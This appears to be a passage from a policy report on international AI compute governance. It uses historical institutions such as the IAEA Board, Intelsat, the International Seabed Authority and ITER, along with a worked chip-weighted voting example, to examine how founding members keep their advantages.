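The Financial Action Task Force wrote rules against money laundering and kept its core membership small. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies rather than as core members, so a country can accept the rules without having a vote on them.

In June 2000 the task force listed 15 jurisdictions as uncooperative, and it later added eight more. Banks treated business with the listed places as riskier, which made ordinary payments slower and more expensive. All 23 changed their laws or practices enough to leave the list by 2006. The task force did not have to persuade its members to impose a full embargo, because banks applied much of the pressure to protect themselves.

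Chip sellers, cloud providers and lenders could respond to a similar list of countries that refused to report their large clusters. Many of these companies already have to check where their chips go, and they could use the list to decide where to look more carefully. The precedent is good evidence that outsiders will pass laws to avoid being listed, but weaker evidence that they will enforce them. The precedent also depends on a financial system in which nearly every country needs access to a few major banks, whereas a country that can buy Chinese chips has less need to satisfy American suppliers.

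### What the statistics show

Statistical studies can include agreements that historians find uninteresting. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, for example, found that stricter terms did not significantly reduce ratifications of environmental treaties. This is mildly encouraging for a compute body with strict terms. But the study weights every ratification equally, and for compute, which states join matters far more than how many.

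*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether growth makes an organisation less effective, in the case of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them, to estimate how much membership adds. Both institutions increased trade most when they had the fewest members. As more states joined, the effect shrank and eventually became statistically insignificant.

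This fits the argument for starting small, but later members also differed from early ones. The founders included large industrial economies with high tariffs to cut, while many later members were poorer countries that were exempted from some of the rules. The average effect could therefore have fallen even if the founders cooperated as closely as before. Similarly, if a compute body first admitted the main chip holders and then 100 states with few chips, its average effect per member would fall, even though the later members would leave developers fewer places to escape the rules.

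### The clubs that did not grow

The four bodies in the historical comparison all survived long enough to become well known, so they make growth look more likely than it is. Researchers write less about clubs that stalled, and hardly at all about those that governments discussed but never founded. Estimating the chance of growth fairly would require counting all these attempts, which nobody appears to have done for export-control clubs.

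Nordhaus cites a broad review of treaties by Barrett with similar findings. Very few treaties on global public goods made countries do significantly more than they would have done anyway, and those that succeeded had penalties from outside the agreement, such as trade restrictions.

Governments have been reluctant to adopt such penalties, even when they liked the idea of a club. In December 2022 the G7 founded the Climate Club, which took its name from Nordhaus's proposal and had 36 members at its full launch a year later. But it has no common carbon price and no tariff on outsiders. In Nordhaus's model, no region joined without the tariff.

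CoCom, the Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, is a less hopeful precedent for chip suppliers. Seven states founded it in 1949, and it had only 17 members when its members dissolved it in 1994. CoCom was strict, but its purpose was to keep technology from a rival, so it never offered that rival terms for joining. A chip suppliers' club that served mainly to hold China back could last as long without ever governing the world's compute.

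## How founders shape the rules that later members find

States that join a compute body late could find its rules hard to change, and founders may keep the advantages they give themselves even after losing the power that earned them. The clearest example is the IAEA, where twelve governments settled the design of the governing board in 1956 and most of that design survives.

### How an advantage lasts

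Votes are the most direct way for a founder to keep its influence. It may hold a reserved seat on the governing council, as the United States and China would in MIRI's draft agreement, or have more votes than other members. A high threshold for decisions can also turn a modest share of the votes into a veto. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), changing members' voting shares requires 85 per cent of the votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that only the United States can block such a change alone, so nobody can reduce its share without its consent.

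A member that pays much of the budget can also threaten to withhold it, and the country that hosts the headquarters controls who may enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva to hear him. A government that feared similar treatment might hesitate to rely on a compute body based in a rival's territory. China's rivals might have this concern about WAICO, which is based in Shanghai.

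Founders can also secure jobs for their nationals. Europe and Japan both wanted to host ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France. Japan gave up its bid in 2005 in return for European support for a Japanese director-general and about a fifth of the staff posts, twice its share of the cost. The IAEA's Statute puts competence first in hiring, but it also calls for attention to members' contributions and to wide geographical recruitment.

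Technical definitions attract less attention, but in a compute body they could shift a lot of power. Suppose a member owns 20,000 chips of a new type. The member has the equivalent of 40,000 H100s if the body's formula counts each chip as two H100s, and 50,000 if it counts each as two and a half. The choice of formula could determine how much the member pays, how many votes it has and which of its sites it must report. Founders would probably appoint the first committee to make that choice.

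Strict amendment rules protect all these advantages, because later members can't remove them without the founders' agreement.

### Twelve governments write the IAEA's Statute

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that countries give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would store and distribute it for peaceful use. The Soviet Union at first wanted states to renounce the use of nuclear weapons before discussing the idea. The United States decided in 1954 to go ahead without the Soviet Union, and drafted a statute with Britain, Canada, France and four uranium producers: Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa.

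The eight struggled to agree on who should sit on the agency's Board of Governors. According to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, they considered giving members votes in proportion to their contributions, but experts advised that the contributions would be too hard to value. They also considered naming the leading nuclear countries as permanent members. But other countries were likely to catch up, a named country might contribute little, and all eight wanted to be on the list.

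In August 1955, the sponsors of the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated a draft statute with 16 Board seats. The full membership would elect only six. The sponsors planned to finish the text before inviting other countries to join, and the agency would begin work after eight ratifications. Many governments objected at the UN that this gave them too little say. The sponsors then promised a full conference and invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India to help revise the draft. The Soviet Union, by then willing to take part, argued in an October note that no country should have a privileged position, but also asked for permanent Board seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

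The enlarged group of twelve met in Washington from February 1956. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, they would create "a colonial situation", as Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, recounts from the agency's archives. India proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and the group built its compromise on that idea. The Board would have 23 seats:

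- five for the members most advanced in nuclear technology
- five for the most advanced member in each region that the leading five did not cover
- two for other uranium producers, shared between Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal
- one for a supplier of technical assistance
- ten for members elected by the General Conference, in which every member has a vote.

The regional rule gave India and Brazil lasting seats without naming them. Developing countries also gained four more elected seats than the 1955 draft had offered. But the twelve negotiating states gained the most. All but Belgium sat on the first Board, and Belgium missed out only because it had to take turns with other states. Annex I of the Statute also gave the twelve states 12 of the 18 seats on the commission that prepared the agency's opening and chose the first holders of the reserved seats.

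Eighty-six states attended the conference in New York that autumn, but they could not change the Board's composition. A South African delegate later recalled that the negotiators had agreed to defend the compromise. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for a second guaranteed elected seat for Africa and the Middle East. Mexico replied that Latin America would then make a similar demand, and the amendment failed. The case suggests that inviting everyone to a founding conference gives later arrivals little influence if a smaller group has already agreed on a package that each of its members is afraid to reopen.

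Seventy states signed the IAEA's Statute. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, when President Eisenhower signed the American ratification. States that signed within 90 days of its opening for signature and then ratified it counted as initial members. Any other state needed the Board's recommendation and the General Conference's approval to become a member, so the founders had a say in who joined later.

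### How later members changed the Board

The compromise left three of the ten elected seats unassigned to any region. Some negotiators understood that one of them would go to Africa and the Middle East, but nobody wrote this down. At the first election in 1957, Morocco stood for that seat and lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed the region three in total, but at the same meeting it again failed to elect an African candidate. Ghana and Tunisia had to attend the Board as non-voting observers until the amendment took effect.

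The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the agency much more to do, and non-nuclear states wanted a larger role in running it. In 1970 the General Conference voted 54 to 9 to expand the Board to 34 seats. The amendment abolished the separate seats for uranium producers, which had lasted 16 years. Belgium had defended those seats in 1956 as "a right accruing to them as producers". Suppliers of a scarce material or component for AI chips might also lose a reserved seat once buyers could find other sources.

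The table combines the Board's size with membership figures that Egypt gave in 1983. The 2025 figure follows from the number of members needed to approve an amendment.

| Year | Reserved seats | Elected seats | IAEA members | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 103 | 33% |
| 2025 | 13 | 22 | About 180 | 19% |

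Later members have therefore gained a majority of the seats, but each now has a smaller chance of sitting on the Board. The outgoing Board still chooses who holds the reserved seats, and the Statute doesn't define "most advanced". Of the nine negotiating states that obtained a lasting seat in 1956, only South Africa has lost it, from 1977 to 1995, during and just after apartheid.

In 1999 the General Conference approved a further expansion to 43 seats, which has still not taken effect. Two thirds of all members must formally accept an amendment, so the number required rises as new members join. It rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or by about 1.3 a year. Acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or by one a year, slightly slower than the requirement. Even if the requirement had stayed at 96, 68 acceptances would still be well short of it.

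The amendment also depends on a list that assigns every member to a region, and 90 per cent of those voting must approve that list. The dispute over the list began with Arab objections to placing Israel in the Middle East group. No existing group has to accept a new country, and a country without a group can't stand for election. Kazakhstan tried for more than 30 years to join a group before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference. Mayhew counts 12 members that still have no group. A compute body with regional seats could avoid this by assigning each state to a region on the day it joins.

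### Safeguards grew while the Board's design stayed

The founders expected the agency mainly to supply nuclear material, with inspections to check how recipients used it. Under the Statute, these safeguards apply only to help provided through the agency or to activities that states ask it to inspect, so a state could join without admitting inspectors. Some founders wanted even weaker safeguards. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how Moscow supported India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards.

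Most governments bought reactors and fuel directly from other countries, and Eisenhower's bank of nuclear material never became important. In the 1960s, pairs of governments began asking the agency to inspect their trade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required its non-nuclear members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the Board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

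Governments made all these changes without amending the Statute's article on safeguards. The changes also made Board seats more valuable, because the Board approves safeguards agreements and decides whether a state has broken them. Countries that had won seats in an agency meant to distribute uranium now oversaw inspections around the world.

A compute registry could develop in the same way. A government might see little reason to help found a body that only collected reports, then find 15 years later that the same council was ordering inspections. Founders could address this by requiring members to agree on new council seats and hold a new vote of all members before the body could order inspections or set limits.

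### Intelsat, the seabed and fusion

Founders' privileges attract powerful states but can make membership less appealing to others. Intelsat, ITER and the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining beyond national waters, each handled this trade-off differently.

| | Intelsat | International Seabed Authority | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1964 | 1994 | 2007 |
| Basis of votes | Use of the satellite system | One vote per member | Contributions to the project |
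| Largest share | United States, at least 50.5% until 1973, then at most 40% | None | EU, 45.6% |
| Protection for other members | Key decisions needed support beyond the United States | Groups of states with shared interests can block decisions | Many important decisions need unanimity |

The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it wanted the diplomatic credit for an international one. The 1964 agreement let new members take up to 17 per cent of the shares in total, which reduced existing members' shares in proportion. Under this limit, the US share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, which implies it began at about 61 per cent.

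Even so, the United States could not make the most important decisions alone. If members did not agree unanimously on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the United States needed the support of others with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant persuading at least one European member. For some of these decisions, the threshold fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. The United States could find that much support outside Europe, so European governments had time to bargain but no permanent veto.

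The founders had called the 1964 agreement interim, and in 1973 a permanent one replaced it. Each member's share of the votes still depended on its use of the system, but the United States could hold no more than 40 per cent. Major decisions on the governing board required two thirds of the votes, or the support of all but three of its members, whatever their shares. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision without allies. It also lost the right to have an American company, Comsat, manage the system. By then the Soviet Union, which had stayed out of the US-led system, had founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, with equal votes for each member.

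The Seabed Authority gives every member one vote, but its rules let the main economic interests block major decisions. Its Council has 36 members, including four large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four large investors in mining them and four exporters. The other 24 represent developing countries' interests and the world's regions. A major decision needs the support of two thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any of these groups opposes it. Three members of a four-member group can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 Council members support.

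The United States did not join even on those terms. Forethought attributes this to the US wanting weighted voting, which developing countries would not accept. That can't be the whole explanation, because the US government signed the 1994 agreement that created the voting groups and reserved a Council seat for the world's largest economy, if it joins. The Senate has never voted on ratification. A powerful state can therefore stay out despite such privileges if its legislature has other objections. Japan, Germany and China, by contrast, joined without weighted votes.

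At ITER, the EU has 45.6 per cent of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1 per cent each. If a simple majority were enough, the EU would need just one partner to win a vote. But the budget, changes in cost sharing, new members and the choice of director-general all require unanimity, so the EU's larger contribution gives it little control over the decisions that matter most. That made it easier for rivals to join, and ITER is one of the few bodies in which the United States, China and Russia share an advanced technology project. But any of the seven can hold up a decision, which would be dangerous in a compute body that had to respond quickly to a new model.

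Forethought's proposed Intelsat-style AGI project would give later members less influence than Intelsat's 1973 agreement did. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The founders would hold 67 per cent of the shares, so if they all agreed they could pass any decision over the objections of every later member, including China if it bought shares.

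### A compute body with changing shares

A body that allocated votes by share of chips would avoid one of the difficulties that defeated weighted voting in 1955, because counting chips is easier than valuing nuclear assistance. It would still have to decide what to do about votes when the shares changed.

Suppose five founders, A to E, together own 95,000 advanced chips, and a sixth country, F, joins a year later with 5,000. Each country has votes in proportion to its chips, and members need two thirds of the votes to change the size at which data centres must report. Over the next ten years, F's stock grows to 55,000 chips while the founders' stocks stay the same. The table compares the votes under three rules.

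| Country | Chips when F joins | Votes if weights stay fixed | Votes if weights follow chips | Votes halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38,000 | 38.0% | 25.3% | 31.7% |
| B | 24,000 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| C | 14,000 | 14.0% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| D | 11,000 | 11.0% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| E | 8,000 | 8.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| F | 5,000 | 5.0% | 36.7% | 20.8% |

With fixed weights, A has more than a third of the votes and can block any change on its own. F owns more chips than any other country but has the fewest votes, so the founders can impose a rule on it that they would find hard to accept themselves. If F left in protest, the body would cover only 63 per cent of the six countries' chips.

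If the weights follow chips, F gains a veto and A loses one. That is fairer to F, but A might refuse to found the body if it expected this. Under the halfway rule, neither country can block a change alone, though either could with B's help. Founders could reach a similar result by updating the weights gradually, which would let A keep most of its influence in the early years, when its participation mattered most.

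If votes are based on chips, a country can gain influence by buying more chips, which would be awkward for a body that might later limit compute. Founders could reduce the problem by capping any one country's share and by using the same chip count to set contributions. If the annual budget were $100 million, F would pay $5 million under the original shares and $36.7 million under the new ones. A country that exaggerated its stock to gain votes would then owe a larger contribution, and one that hid chips to save money would lose votes.

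Large owners could also agree among themselves and ignore everyone else. With updated weights, A, C and F would have 71 per cent of the votes and could change the reporting threshold without the other three. The EU deals with a similar problem by requiring two majorities. A proposal from the European Commission normally needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. In the example, if a change also needed the support of four of the six countries, A, C and F would have to win over at least one more.

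### Keeping the rules open to change

EU voting weights are based on population figures that change every year, so governments don't have to renegotiate them whenever one country grows faster than another. Spain proposed a similar formula for the IAEA in the 1980s. The Board's reserved seats would go to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency, and the Board would grow automatically with the membership. Chile warned that Latin America's relative representation would fall, and the Soviet Union saw no need for such a radical change. Such a formula is much easier to adopt at the founding because no country has a seat to lose yet.

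Review dates are simpler to agree on, but they may achieve little. The IAEA's Statute only required members to discuss, at their fifth annual conference, whether to hold a general review. Intelsat's founders promised more by calling their first agreement interim. Forethought's proposed AGI project would also begin with interim terms, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That could leave the founders' terms in place for almost 20 years if progress toward AGI slowed.

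The default that applies if members cannot agree at the review probably matters more than the review's date. If the old weights continue, the countries that benefit from them have no reason to compromise. If the weights instead follow current chip holdings automatically unless two thirds of members choose something else, those countries have to offer the other members something. Founders who wanted a real review could write that second default into the treaty.

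Rotating seats give small countries a turn without making the council too large to work. At the IAEA, elected members serve for two years and can't immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. But rotation is slow when a large region has few seats. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that a member from Africa, the Middle East or South Asia waited more than nine years on average between terms, compared with less than six elsewhere. Developing countries also pointed out that members with reserved seats never had to step down. In a compute body, the chips, the thresholds and the leading companies could all change during a nine-year wait.

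Founders can also leave some questions for the organisation to settle later. The Americans who led the early IAEA negotiations kept the draft general, partly to save time, and left matters such as the headquarters location until the agency existed. The agency signed its headquarters agreement with Austria in December 1957, according to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*. The founders of a compute body could put the voting rules in the treaty and leave the definition of an advanced chip to a technical committee. Later members would then need seats on that committee, because otherwise the founders would keep control of the definition, which is the most important rule.

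### Whether power matters more than the text

Sceptics would reply that a founding text has little effect in the end, because only powerful countries get the rules changed. China's entry to the IAEA in 1984 supports this view. The Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to create another reserved seat for China, which took a seat that year, six years before the amendment formally took effect. By then, African and Asian members had been asking for more elected seats for seven years without success.

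When rules are too hard to amend, powerful members can also replace the whole organisation. When some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade resisted new obligations in the 1990s, the leading traders withdrew and founded the World Trade Organization under a separate treaty. The others had to accept the new rules or lose their trading rights with the largest markets. Gruber described this as go-it-alone power, and the United States and China could use it against a compute body whose rules they disliked.

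Even the long survival of the IAEA's reserved seats is weaker evidence of the text's influence than it seems, because the United States, Russia, France and Britain are still among the leading nuclear countries and might sit on any board that governments designed today. A better test is a country whose importance grew after the rules were written. Kazakhstan became the world's largest uranium producer, and the Statute counts uranium production when it ranks members for reserved seats. Yet for three decades Kazakhstan could not even stand for an elected seat, because no regional group would admit it.

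China's power won it a new seat, but existing members lost almost nothing, because none had to give one up. A compute body could add a seat for a rising power just as easily, but voting shares add up to 100 per cent, so one country can gain only if another loses. At the IMF, the United States can still use the 85 per cent rule to block any reduction in its share, although China's economy has grown enormously since the shares were first set.

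On this evidence, the founding text matters least to the largest powers and most to countries in the middle. The United States or China could probably obtain a seat on a compute body whenever it chose to join. Malaysia, Brazil or Kenya would have much less chance of improving its terms later. Morocco's defeat in 1957 suggests that such countries should get any promise of a seat in writing before they sign.
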